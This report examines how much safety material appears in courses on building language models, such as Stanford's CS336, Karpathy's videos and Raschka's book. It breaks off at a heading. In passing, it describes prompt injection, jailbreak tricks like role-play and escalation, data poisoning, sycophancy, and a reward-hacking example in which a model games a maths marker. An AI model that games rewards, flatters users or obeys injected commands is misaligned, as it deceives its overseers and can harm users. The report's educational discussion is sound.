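# Should introductory courses on building language models include safety material?

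## What does a course on building a language model teach, and what counts as safety material?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training that makes them behave as assistants. Universities, publishers and individual programmers now offer courses, books and video series in which learners write a language model's code themselves and train the result. This report calls all of these building courses. Stanford's CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, is one of the more demanding. Its staff compare it to operating-systems classes in which students write a whole operating system. In spring 2026 its five assignments ran from splitting up text to training a model on maths problems.

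Nearly everything in a course on building a language model is capability content, which teaches how to make a model work or work better. The dispute is over whether the course should also include safety material, which covers how models cause harm or pursue unintended aims, how people misuse them, and how to detect or prevent these problems. This section describes the capability content first because safety material might fit into several of the steps in building a model.

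### From raw text to a chatbot

Learners first build a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a number. Most English words become a single token, but words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

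The learner next builds the network, which turns each token number into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. The standard design is the transformer, in which an operation called attention lets the list at each position take in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. When the learner first runs the network, its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are random, so the output is gibberish.

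Pretraining fixes that. It is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The learner needs a number for how wrong the predictions are, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

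In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model predicting the phrase "So long and thanks for all the" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77. The loss over those two tokens is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, (0.82 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.54. The loss would be zero if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1, while a correct token given a probability of 1/8 would add 2.08 to the sum. Training then uses gradient descent to calculate whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this over billions of tokens or more.

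That formula rewards likely text, whether it is true or false, kind or cruel. If "he" often follows "The professor said that" in the training text, the model will learn the association along with the grammar.

Scaling is the study of how much a model improves when it is made bigger or trained for longer. Jurafsky and Martin report that the best numbers of parameters and training tokens for a given amount of computation C both grow roughly as the square root of C. With four times the computation, it is therefore best to train a model about twice the size on about twice as much text. Stanford's students fit a curve of this kind to the results of small training runs and use it to predict the results of larger ones.

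Courses also cover the text used for training. Most open models start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's repeated snapshots of the web, which are full of duplicates, menus and junk. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, part of a free course by the researcher Nathan Lambert, laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use, and often keep between 5 and 50 trillion tokens. The stated purpose of Stanford's filtering exercise is to improve model performance. But filtering is also a safety decision, and a difficult one because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, classifiers that remove toxic text also remove harmless writing in minority dialects, and models trained on the filtered text are somewhat less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity.

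*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that varied how the pretraining text portrayed AI systems. All four versions of the model then went through the same later training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in one step and 26,000 in the next. The versions whose pretraining text included favourable accounts of AI still behaved better than the baselines. If that holds up more widely, a lesson on choosing data is partly a lesson on safety, even if the teacher doesn't present it as one.

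Evaluation means measuring how well the model works. Students can compute its loss on text that was not in its training data, usually in the form of perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss (about 1.7 in the example above). They can also give it a common test such as MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, including law and medicine. Such tests leak onto the web and from there into training data, which inflates the scores, so a decent course teaches students to check for contamination.

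By this point the learner has a base model, which only continues text. The RLHF Book gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity.

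Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. It has several steps:

- In instruction tuning, the learner trains the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, with the same loss as before but counted only over the response.
- In preference training, people (or another model) pick the better of two answers. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a reward function r to those choices and then trains the model towards answers with high reward. The usual assumption, as Wang (2025), in *Post-Training and Safety Alignment*, sets it out for a class in San Diego, is that the chance of people preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is the sigmoid of r₁ − r₂. A reward gap of 1 thus means a 73% chance. DPO, direct preference optimization, is a simpler way to train on the same pairs, without a separate reward model.
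- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, such as arithmetic, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

### Kinds of safety material

People who want "more safety" in a course on building language models can mean different things, and a course may cover one of these well and leave out another.

Bias and toxicity are social harms, which can occur without malicious use or a malfunction. For example, speech recognisers make more mistakes with older speakers and with speakers of African American English. Stanford's 2022 course CS324 had students compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences about a software developer that differ only in "he" and "she". Jurafsky and Martin also include harms to individual users, such as emotional dependence and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user says). Ready-made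 tests exist for several of these harms, so they are easy to include in a lesson on evaluation.

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, such as a fraudster, a propagandist, or someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Much of what a building course teaches is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge or skill serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a learner who can train a model on pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer can also swap the labels and train it to comply.

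Refusal training is the main defence that model makers build into the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as setting hard boundaries on behaviour, which developers then test with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the refusals). It needs little data. In their draft textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding 500 safety examples to a large instruction-tuning set substantially reduced a model's harmfulness. Refusal training is the safety material closest to what building courses already do, because it uses the same code with different examples.

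To test for dangerous behaviour, a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's system, looks for the worst thing it can get the model to do, whereas an ordinary benchmark reports an average. Dangerous behaviour can do more harm in agents, which are models that can act in the world by calling other programs. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a web page or document that the agent reads. A tester needs to find out whether the agent will obey such a command, for example by emptying the user's bank account.

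The remaining problem is systems that pursue unintended aims. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) borrows Wikipedia's definition of a misaligned system as one that pursues some objectives, but not the intended ones. Wang gives students a case study in which someone orders a robot to develop a cure for cancer, and asks them what could go wrong. Sycophancy is a mild version that already exists. The makers wanted a helpful model, but the training rewarded answers that people liked, and people like flattery. Jurafsky and Martin give one sentence to the extreme version, the worry that an advanced model might pursue goals of its own that conflict with human interests and do mass harm. Refusal training doesn't solve this problem, because a model could refuse every question about bombs and still pursue aims its makers never wanted.

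### Two senses of "alignment"

In course titles, "alignment" is often just another name for post-training, though a prospective student may reasonably take it to mean safety material. In safety research, the word means getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Wood-Thomas (2022), in *AI Alignment and LLMs*, used it this way in a Princeton course on language models, starting from the question of how to create an agent that behaves as humans want.

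Vu's lecture *Instruction tuning & alignment* (2026) is a clear example of the second usage. Its "AI alignment pipeline" consists of pretraining, instruction tuning and RLHF, and safety is one goal of post-training, alongside code, maths and creativity. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) describes an even broader usage, in which alignment means transferring a general-purpose model to specific tasks. By that definition, someone who tunes a model to write database queries has aligned it. Teachers know the word is ambiguous, and a slide in *Alignment of LLMs (Part 1)*, a university lecture, includes the question "What alignment are you talking about?" and lists instruction following, safety, hallucination, personalisation and adaptation to a task or domain as possible answers.

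The two senses are hard to separate because the same techniques serve both. Preference training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so what the model gets better at depends on the pairs of answers used. Jurafsky and Martin remark that it can improve anything from dessert recipes to the avoidance of harm. In their 2025 draft, they give alignment two aims, making models helpful and making them non-harmful, and a lecturer short of time can cover the first and say little about the second.

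Stanford's 2026 schedule for CS336 uses "alignment" for material that is not always about safety. The fifth assignment is titled "Alignment and Reasoning RL". Its required part has students train a model to reason through maths problems, and safety methods such as DPO are in an optional second part. Lecture 17 is listed as "Alignment - multimodality". Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, a machine-made summary of the recording, describes a lecture on models that handle images as well as text and mentions no safety topic. In that lecture, alignment means training a system so that the numbers representing a picture are close to the numbers representing its caption. A machine summary can miss a passing remark, but the lecture was evidently not about safety. A student could do the required alignment work and attend the alignment lecture without considering how a model might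 hurt anybody, though they would have learned the training methods that safety work relies on.

### Learners and positions

University students are the easiest of the three audiences for this teaching to reach, because teachers can require them to take exams and complete assignments. Students in CS336 are expected to know Python, calculus and machine learning beforehand, and are warned that they will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

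People also use the same material to teach themselves at home. Stanford puts its lectures on YouTube and lists cloud providers that in March 2026 rented out a top-end graphics processor for roughly $5 to $7.50 an hour. Others work through Sebastian Raschka's book *Build a Large Language Model (from Scratch)*. Its publisher, Manning, notes that readers can load weights (a trained model's stored parameters) released by OpenAI instead of paying for a large pretraining run. Thomas (2025) blogged about working through the book and had reached its fifth chapter, on how to write the loss function, in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*. Such readers can skip any chapter, so a required safety unit would not bind them.

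People training for safety research also need to know how to build models, because their experiments involve training and altering them. Some safety courses teach this directly, such as Wang's, which covers next-token prediction, RLHF and DPO. People on this path will encounter safety material even if courses on building models leave it out.

There are four main views on what these courses should contain. One is that teaching the mechanics is enough. On this view, someone who has trained a model knows where its behaviour comes from and will judge its risks better than someone who hasn't, so a course contributes to safety just by teaching model building well.

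Others would teach safety material in a standalone course on safety or ethics. They argue that the subject needs specialist teachers and more time than a crowded course on building models can spare, and that a single lecture at the end would teach very little.

Advocates of embedded teaching want safety material in the model-building course rather than in a separate one. They argue that learners should study each risk at the step where it arises, such as when filtering data or choosing preference pairs, and that many learners will never take a second course.

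The remaining view is that such courses should be limited because the skills they teach are dual-use, and every good course increases the number of people who could train a model for harm or remove the safeguards from an existing one. People who hold this view would decide who should learn these skills, and how much of the teaching should be public, before discussing what safety material to add.

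## How much safety material do these courses contain now?

Four of Stanford's language-model syllabi are online, from 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto lectured in all four courses. Readers can therefore compare the safety material over time, while most other courses on building language models show it at only one point. Three surveys of university syllabi cover many more courses, but they count ethics content in AI courses of every kind, not safety content in courses on building language models.

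### Stanford, 2022 to 2026

Stanford's *Calendar* for CS324 in winter 2022 lists an introduction and a lecture on capabilities in the first week, then two lectures on harms in the second. One dealt with stereotypes and with systems that work worse for some groups, the other with toxicity and disinformation. Later lectures covered privacy and data poisoning (planting text in the training data to corrupt the resulting model), copyright law, and the carbon emissions from training. Together with the two on harms, they made up five of the 14 lectures before the guest speakers and student presentations. Only the emissions lecture came after the course had turned to building models.

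The notes that Stanford published for the first harms lecture are fairly concrete. For example, they cover StereoSet, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A score of 50 means no preference. Three versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 56.4, 58.2 and 60.0 from smallest to largest, so the larger versions were more biased on this test. The notes also describe a feedback loop in which people stop using a system that works badly for them, the developers then get less data from them, and the next version serves them even worse. The lecturers linked these harms directly to the capability content, arguing that better models attract more users and that more use generally means more harm in total.

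They also looked at examples from other fields, including the boards that review research on human subjects and the biomedical researchers who expelled a colleague for breaking their rules on gene editing. They acknowledged that many technical fixes for bias don't work in practice.

The same notes list a lecture on the centralization of power as the fifteenth of the course. The calendar has a guest talk by Maxwell Nye in that slot, so it isn't clear whether the lecture was given. Neither the list of harms nor the calendar includes systems that pursue unintended aims. CS324 treated safety mostly as a matter of social harm, with some attention to misuse.

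CS336 students write a great deal of code, whereas CS324 students discussed papers, so a direct comparison of lecture counts would be a little unfair. The changes within CS336 are easier to interpret. In the syllabus from Stanford (2024), the fifth assignment is called "Alignment", and students annotate data for instruction tuning and then implement RLHF. In the syllabus from Stanford (2025), the assignment requires maths reasoning and makes safety methods optional, and Stanford kept this form in 2026.

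| Year | Required fifth assignment | Optional part | Lectures on post-training and "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Annotate instruction data, implement RLHF | None listed | Two called "Alignment" |
| 2025 | Instruction-style tuning and reinforcement learning for maths | Safety alignment methods such as DPO | Three, all with "Alignment" in the title |
| 2026 | The same as in 2025 | The same as in 2025 | Two on post-training, one called "Alignment - multimodality" |

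The course sites carry no explanation for the change.

How much safety material the students lost depends on what they used RLHF for in the 2024 assignment. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the next year's optional handout, Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025). Its training data are in a folder labelled for the fifth assignment of spring 2024, and one of its links leads to 2024 code, so the staff probably reused much of the older assignment.

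If the handout's problems were required in 2024, safety was a sizeable minority of the required work. The problems before preference training are worth 53 points. Twelve are for measuring how often the model gives unsafe answers and for trying to get it to help with something malicious. The other 41 are for factual knowledge, school maths, chat quality and the training itself. The introduction also presents safety as a secondary goal, promising a model much better at following instructions "(and refusing malicious ones)".

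Since 2025, students have been able to pass CS336 without doing any of this. The instruction-tuning step in the optional part alone takes about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. That would cost someone studying at home roughly $48 to $79 at the prices Stanford listed in June 2025. The number of students who attempt the optional part is unknown.

### Safety material that the titles don't show

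No lecture title in the 2026 schedule mentions safety, but the lectures do contain some safety material. In an outsider's notes on the 2025 evaluation lecture, *CS336 Lecture 12*, one of the 16 headings is on safety benchmarks. That section covers sets of harmful requests used to test whether a model refuses, and the problem that a model which refuses everything gets a perfect score but is useless. It also covers jailbreaks, including research in which prompts optimised to break one model worked on others.

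The 2026 lecture seems to have had similar material. Summify's summary of it lists HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, and AIR-Bench, which ties categories of harm to regulations. According to the summary, the lecturer also explained that what counts as safe depends on law, politics and social norms.

Neither is a good source. Summify's text is machine-generated, and the notes misspell SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, as "SweetBench", which looks like a speech recogniser's mistake. But the two describe lectures a year apart and both report a safety segment, so each lecture probably had one.

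Both also mention tests in which an agent tries to break into computer systems. The notes list these among the agent benchmarks, next to tests of programming. A safety researcher would see them as measurements of dangerous behaviour, but whether students do depends on what the lecturer says about them. According to Summify, the 2026 lecture did bring up dual use.

The data lectures also contain some safety material. *CS336 Lecture 13*, from the same outsider's notes on the 2025 course, explains how someone can poison a training set by editing a public source such as Wikipedia just before its owners release a copy. It also discusses offensive text in Common Crawl, and models that memorise passages and repeat them word for word. Two of its 21 headings are about copyright. According to Summify, copyright was again a main theme of the first data lecture in 2026, and the second covered filtering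 for toxicity. CS324 had counted copyright as one of the harms of language models, though many safety researchers would leave it out.

Students also have to write some safety code. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 4 (data)* (2025) requires them to build filters for harmful content and personal information, and then to train models on different versions of the data to see how each choice affects performance. So the required work still includes safety material, though more of it is in the data assignment than in the one called "Alignment".

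The kind of safety material has also changed. CS324 spent most of its time on bias, toxicity and other social harms. The safety material in CS336 is mainly about refusals, jailbreaks and filtering. These topics suit a course where students write code, because students can build or measure each of them. Neither course's published schedule includes systems with unintended aims.

Some lecturers elsewhere cover safety at greater length. Slides from a University of Toronto course in winter 2025 explain uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to the risk of, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon beyond what existing technology allows. They also describe tricks red teams use to get round a refusal, such as asking the model to play a role or escalating gradually over several turns.

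*Ethics, Safety and Deployment* (2026), a March lecture in a course on language processing, explains how to audit for bias by swapping the demographic details in otherwise identical inputs and comparing the outputs. The lecturer warns that this catches only one dimension of bias, since bias can also come from labelling or from how users interpret an answer. The lecture also explains that safety is hard partly because there are unlimited ways to rephrase a request that a filter is meant to block. CS336 students could follow all of this material.

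### Videos, books and free online courses

The best-known public materials have less safety material than Stanford, and what they have is usually outside the part where learners build the model.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes the most popular videos of this kind. In *Let's build GPT* (2023) he writes a small transformer line by line and trains it on Shakespeare, and in a longer video from 2024 he reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2. Both videos are almost entirely about capabilities. His video on tokenizers includes some safety material. In it he says that tokenization can cause security and safety problems, and he shows how with a token made from the Reddit username SolidGoldMagikarp. The name was common enough in the text used to build the tokenizer to get its own token, but it hardly appeared in the text used to train the model, so the model never learned what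 to do with it. Users who typed it got evasions, insults and other strange behaviour.

His fullest treatment of safety is in *Intro to Large Language Models* (2023), a one-hour talk for a general audience. Roughly the last 15 minutes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, with examples of each. Viewers don't write any code, though, and someone who goes straight to the videos on building models will miss the talk.

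Nanochat, which Karpathy released in October 2025, is code for training a small chatbot, from the tokenizer to a web page for talking to the result. He advertised it as the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy. The $100 pays for about four hours on a machine with eight H100s. The standard tests in that release covered science, general knowledge, school maths and programming, and none checked whether the chatbot refuses dangerous requests. An optional reinforcement learning stage trained the model on school maths problems, much the same task as in Stanford's required assignment.

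Karpathy intends nanochat as the final project of LLM101n, a planned course. Its published outline has 17 chapters, with three on making the code run faster and none on safety.

Sebastian Raschka's *Build a Large Language Model (from Scratch)* is similar. Its seven chapters go from an overview of language models, through attention and pretraining, to instruction tuning. In the sixth, readers turn their model into a spam filter. In the seventh, they tune a model on 1,100 instructions and responses, then have a second model grade the answers for quality. The printed chapters don't cover preference training, but the book's online code includes a DPO notebook in which the preferred answer is the more polite one. A reader who understands the notebook could use the same code to train refusals, but would have to think of that themselves.

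Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, has a free course whose first chapter includes a short lesson on bias. Learners use an older model, BERT, to fill in the missing job in two sentences, one about a man and one about a woman. It fills in lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic for the man, and nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute for the woman. The course also warns that fine-tuning such a model on one's own data won't remove the bias. This is a good exercise that takes only a few lines of code, but learners run it on somebody else's model, long before the chapter in which they train a language model from scratch.

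The free courses from fast.ai teach deep learning in general, so they are only partly courses on building language models. The 2020 version of the main course already included a lesson on data ethics, taught by fast.ai co-founder Rachel Thomas. The current version offers the same recording as bonus material, outside the main sequence. The lesson uses case studies and links to tools for checking bias. It predates ChatGPT and most of the work on jailbreaks and agents.

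Fast.ai also has a whole course on data ethics. Rachel Thomas (2020) described its six lessons in *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course*. They cover disinformation, bias, ethical foundations, privacy, the incentives of Silicon Valley, and companies that extract data and profit from countries they know little about. Thomas first taught the course as an evening class for working professionals, and it has no prerequisites. Fast.ai's learners therefore have more ethics teaching available than learners on most courses about building language models, but they have to look for it.

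These materials change often, and an author may mention risks that the contents page doesn't list. But when safety is missing from the contents page, no exercise makes the learner deal with it. A Stanford student has to write a filter for harmful text, while someone who trains nanochat or works through Raschka's seven chapters can build a working chatbot without checking how it responds to a harmful request.

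### What the surveys of syllabi count

The oldest of the three surveys, by Saltz and colleagues (2019), covered the 186 AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 highest-ranked computer science programmes in the United States. The researchers looked for any ethics-related topic in each course's description or syllabus. They found that 36 courses had one, including some that were ethics courses. In the talk *AI Ethics for All*, Fiesler, a co-author of the survey, says that 12% of the technical classes explicitly mentioned ethics, privacy or something similar. The two figures are consistent if about 170 of the 186 courses were technical and about 20 of those had some ethics. The researchers counted generously, so a single word about privacy could be enough for a course to be included.

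*More Than “If Time Allows”* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) analysed the topics taught in 31 standalone AI ethics courses from 22 American universities and 20 technical courses from 12. Of the standalone courses, 87% covered bias, 71% automation and robots, 55% law and policy, and 32% privacy. About a quarter covered the future of AI, a category that included both superintelligence and the future of jobs. In the technical courses, the most common topics by far were bias, fairness and privacy, which Garrett and her co-authors suspect teachers often treat as mathematical concepts. Three of the 20 taught differential privacy, a technique that limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data.

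More strikingly, most technical courses left ethics to the last two classes. One raised it on the first day, and another listed it for discussion only "if time allows", the phrase used in the paper's title. By comparison, CS324 was unusual in having its harms lectures in the second week. CS336 in 2024 was more typical, with its alignment assignment coming out a week before the final lecture.

Garrett and colleagues don't claim that their sample is representative. They found most of the standalone courses in a list to which instructors had added their own syllabi, which favours instructors who are active on social media, and they had only a short description of some technical courses. All of these courses predate ChatGPT.

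*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026), presented at the computer science education conference SIGCSE, is the newest and largest survey. It covered 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top American universities and found at least some AI ethics content in 83, or just under 9%. Most of the 83 are technical courses, and most give ethics only one or two sessions. The usual themes were bias, privacy, transparency and social impact.

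The 12% and 9% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that ethics teaching has declined. The 12% is a share of technical courses, while the 9% is a share of all AI-related courses in the sample, including any that are wholly about ethics. The two teams also drew on different universities and used different rules for what to count. In both periods, a large majority of the AI courses surveyed had no visible ethics content.

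None of the three surveys measured safety material in courses on building language models. Courses on computer vision and on language models count the same in these surveys. A lecture on fairness in lending decisions would count as ethics though it teaches nothing about jailbreaks, and an exercise in refusal training might not count if the syllabus called it "post-training".

A syllabus can be a badly misleading guide to how much safety material a course contains. The public 2024 syllabus for CS336 doesn't contain the words "ethics", "safety" or "privacy", so someone surveying syllabuses would probably have recorded no safety material, although students that year were probably doing red-teaming as required work. The 2025 syllabus does mention "safety alignment methods", so a generous counter might have marked the course as a yes, even though red-teaming became optional that year. Syllabus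 surveys will also miss a safety segment in an evaluation lecture. The true share of building courses with some safety material could be well above 9%, but nobody has done the count that would settle it.

### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

Garrett and colleagues note that, to be accredited, a computer science programme in the United States has to give its students an understanding of ethical, legal, security and social issues. But universities decide how to teach these issues.

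The CS2023 guidelines, which the main professional societies for computing and AI wrote together, make "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" one of their 17 areas of knowledge and include a unit on the subject in most of the technical areas. The unit in the AI area is called "Applications and Societal Impact". Its core topics, which every computer science graduate should study, include bias in data and algorithms, privacy, explainability, human oversight, sustainability, and an overview of how large language models work and where they fall short.

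The guidelines call for much more ethics than the surveys found. If departments followed them closely, ethics would appear in far more than a tenth of AI courses. The gap doesn't prove that departments ignore the guidelines, which describe a whole degree. A department could cover much of the list in one required ethics course and keep its machine learning courses purely technical. Most of the syllabi, at least in the 2019 and 2020 surveys, also predate any curriculum a department could have rewritten in response to the guidelines.

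The guidelines would affect building courses less than you might expect from the numbers. Their list is closer to CS324's harms lectures than to refusal training or red-teaming, so a department could follow it and still produce graduates who have never tested a model for dangerous behaviour. They are also written for undergraduate degrees, whereas CS336 expects its students to have already taken machine learning, and most people who train a model from Karpathy's code or Raschka's book aren't doing it for a degree.

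## Does knowing how a model is built make people better judges of its risks?

Most courses on building language models contain little safety material. Some people believe that training a model makes learners better judges of its risks. If that were true, these courses would contribute to safety even without a lesson on it.

Knowing how a model is built might be necessary for judging its risks well, might only help, or might be enough. Safety material would be redundant only if this knowledge were enough, and there is fairly good evidence that it isn't. It probably does help, though the studies that support this are small or measure something slightly different. Whether it is necessary depends on what someone has to decide, and most policy decisions seem to need only the basics.

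### The case for building

Percy Liang teaches CS336 because he thinks researchers are "becoming detached from the technical details" of language models. The course tries to fix this by having students build everything, he wrote in a post on X that the blog post *stanford cs336 spring 2025* reproduces. *Language Modeling from Scratch Overview and Tokenization* (2025), a learner's notes on the first lecture, summarizes the course's philosophy as "To understand it, you have to build it." Stanford calls a deep understanding of these models "essential for scientists and engineers alike".

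A programmer can train or run a model by calling a few functions that somebody else wrote, without knowing what they do, and this is fine until something breaks. A writer in the MLSystems Book Newsletter argues that failures move up through the layers of a system, and that anyone trying to understand them has to work back down. The strange replies to SolidGoldMagikarp are a good example. Users saw an insult in the chat window, but the problem had started with the tokenizer, which someone who had never built one would have been unlikely to guess.

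On this argument, the benefit comes from doing the work oneself. CS336 lets students ask a chatbot about concepts but forbids them to have it solve the problems. The staff advise students to turn off AI autocomplete because they have found that it makes engaging deeply with the material much harder. Nobody can enforce these rules on someone learning at home. A learner who has an AI write all the code may finish with a working model but not much more understanding than they started with.

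Liang is talking about research skill, and neither his post nor the course description mentions risk. The lecturer of a course from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies how neural networks work internally, sees a wider purpose. The lecturer calls the subject "a bulwark against intellectual abdication" and hopes that AI will amplify human comprehension instead of replacing it, but presents this as one view among many in the field.

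### What a learner can see by building

A learner who writes the loss function sees that it has no term for truth or safety. Suppose that 70% of the training passages on a question repeat a myth and 30% give the correct answer, and that each answer is a single token. The model gets its lowest average loss, 0.61, by giving the myth a probability of 0.7. If it gave the correct answer 0.9 and the myth 0.1, its loss would rise to 1.64. Training on that text therefore makes the model favor the myth, although nobody intended this and the code has no bug. Someone who has worked through this calculation will be less surprised when a fluent model is wrong, and will know to look at the data or at later training to fix it.

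A language model predicts each token from the text so far. That text also serves as its memory of the conversation, so anyone who edits the text edits the memory. According to course notes from Calvin University, a user can get a model to "rationalize" a statement by putting it in the prompt. For example, a user could insert a wrong diagnosis as though the model had already given it, and the model may well produce a justification for it. A learner who understands this has good reason not to treat a model's explanation of its answer as a report of how it reached the answer.

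The code also contains no description of the behaviour. Nothing in Karpathy's program for training on Shakespeare mentions characters or speeches, yet the trained model writes lines of dialogue with names above them. A learner who dislikes something the model does can't fix it by deleting a line. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this by saying that developers grow AIs. Their example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. They think it would be bad if the developers did this on purpose, and bad in a different way if they were pushing Grok in some other direction and couldn't predict the result. A person who pictures a chatbot as a list of instructions will tend to assume the developers did it on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that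 such an incident can have both causes.

Building a model also makes it obvious that training and use are separate phases. When training ends, the learner saves the parameters to a file, and the program that generates text only reads that file, so chatting with the model doesn't change it. Training a large model takes a huge cluster of processors for months, but anyone who gets a copy of the file can run it on far less hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international treaty to stop the race towards superintelligence, say its drafters could treat the two phases differently. They add that the separation holds for current methods, and that the drafters would have to be ready to change the treaty if the algorithms changed.

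The exercises in reinforcement learning can teach something closer to what worries safety researchers. Suppose a student's program for marking maths answers gives a point whenever the right number appears anywhere in the response. If the answer is 42, a model that lists every number from 1 to 100 gets the point, and training will strengthen that habit. The reward goes up, but the model gets no better at maths. Sycophancy arises in the same way when the reward comes from human approval instead of a marking program.

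All of this is relevant to risk, and a course can teach it without mentioning safety. But students won't necessarily make the connection. A student who spends an evening closing the loophole in the marking program may remember it as an annoying bug. In ten minutes, a teacher could make sure everyone sees that a more capable system could find loopholes in what its makers ask for.

Students can also learn only so much from small models. According to *CS336 Lecture 1*, another learner's notes, the lecture acknowledges that small models won't reproduce all the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A learner's own model is too small to have the abilities that worry people most. The lessons that carry over are mostly mechanics and a way of thinking. A student can use a scaling curve to predict the loss of a model ten times larger, but can't tell from the loss whether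 that model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

### Does building change how people think about models?

The most direct evidence comes from a Finnish university. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) describes a tool that trains a small transformer, with about 2 million or 4 million parameters, in a web browser on an ordinary laptop. Students choose a collection of text, such as children's stories, and watch the output change from random characters to fairly coherent sentences within minutes.

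First-year computing students used it for a week's homework, before their course had introduced machine learning. Before and after the homework, they wrote short answers on how and why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text. Among the 162 students who completed everything, the number who blamed the training data rose from 20 to 62. Mentions of two misconceptions, that the model had searched the web badly or had mistranslated from English into Finnish, fell from 37 to 10.

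That is a large change for one homework assignment, and the misconceptions that declined were plain errors. But the study had no control group, so some students might have improved because they answered the same question twice or read about the subject in between. The homework also required students to choose data sets and observe the effects, which comes close to giving them the answer "training data".

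Students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. This is a good explanation for why a model with 4 million parameters produces nonsense, but a much worse one for why a commercial chatbot trained on trillions of tokens still cites court cases that don't exist. A student who applied it to the chatbot might conclude that more data will eliminate errors. A course on building models should probably warn learners about this mistake.

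Pope and Tedre didn't ask about risk, so their study supports only the first half of the argument, that building a model improves people's understanding of it. They also report that students moved away from describing the model as an autonomous or intelligent agent, and count this as progress, which it certainly is for a tiny text generator. It is less clear whether thinking this way helps people judge larger systems, because experts disagree about whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with its own aims.

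A larger set of studies looks at what people who know more about AI want to do with it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it. Most of the people they polled expected the opposite, and so, it seems, did 36 executives at a European insurance company, who all said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more.

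The researchers use "literacy" to mean objective knowledge of AI. In six of their seven studies, they measured it with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions. The longer test covers where companies use algorithms, how the technology works, good practice and regulation. The other study compared 27 countries, measuring literacy with an index of AI talent based on job titles, coursework and programming activity. Neither the tests nor the index measures whether a person can build a model.

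In a study of 1,006 people representative of the United States, participants said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as writing a funny story or planning a business. Each extra correct answer on the 25-question test went with a 0.1-point lower preference for AI on a seven-point scale, so someone who got ten more answers right would be about a point less keen on AI. People with low scores were also more likely to agree that AI seems magical, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in preference. In a further study of 1,000 people, feelings of awe also helped account for it statistically.

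The pattern depends on the task. In the last study, people with lower scores were more receptive to AI than people with higher scores for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. The reverse was true for tasks that don't, such as computation. This fits the researchers' explanation that awe makes people receptive to AI, since computers doing arithmetic are unlikely to inspire awe.

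People who want courses to demystify AI, a common aim of such teaching, can take some encouragement from this. AI Engineer, which runs a conference for software developers, describes a workshop in which Ishan Anand teaches web developers how a language model works. Its stated mission is to break Arthur C. Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. If awe leads people to hand tasks to AI without thinking, understanding how it works may help protect them against that.

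However, people who are less keen to use AI don't necessarily judge its risks better. Tully and colleagues asked the 1,000 people how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or damage their humanity and their connections with each other. Those who knew less about AI were more afraid of it and thought it less capable, but they were still more willing to use it. Fear therefore can't explain their willingness. When the researchers took fear and perceived capability into account, the link between knowing less about AI and being willing to use it became stronger.

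People who knew more tended to be less enthusiastic about using AI and less afraid of it. These results don't support the expectation that technical education will make the public more worried about advanced AI. They also can't show that knowledge changed anyone's attitude, because the researchers measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything.

### What experts know and what they fear

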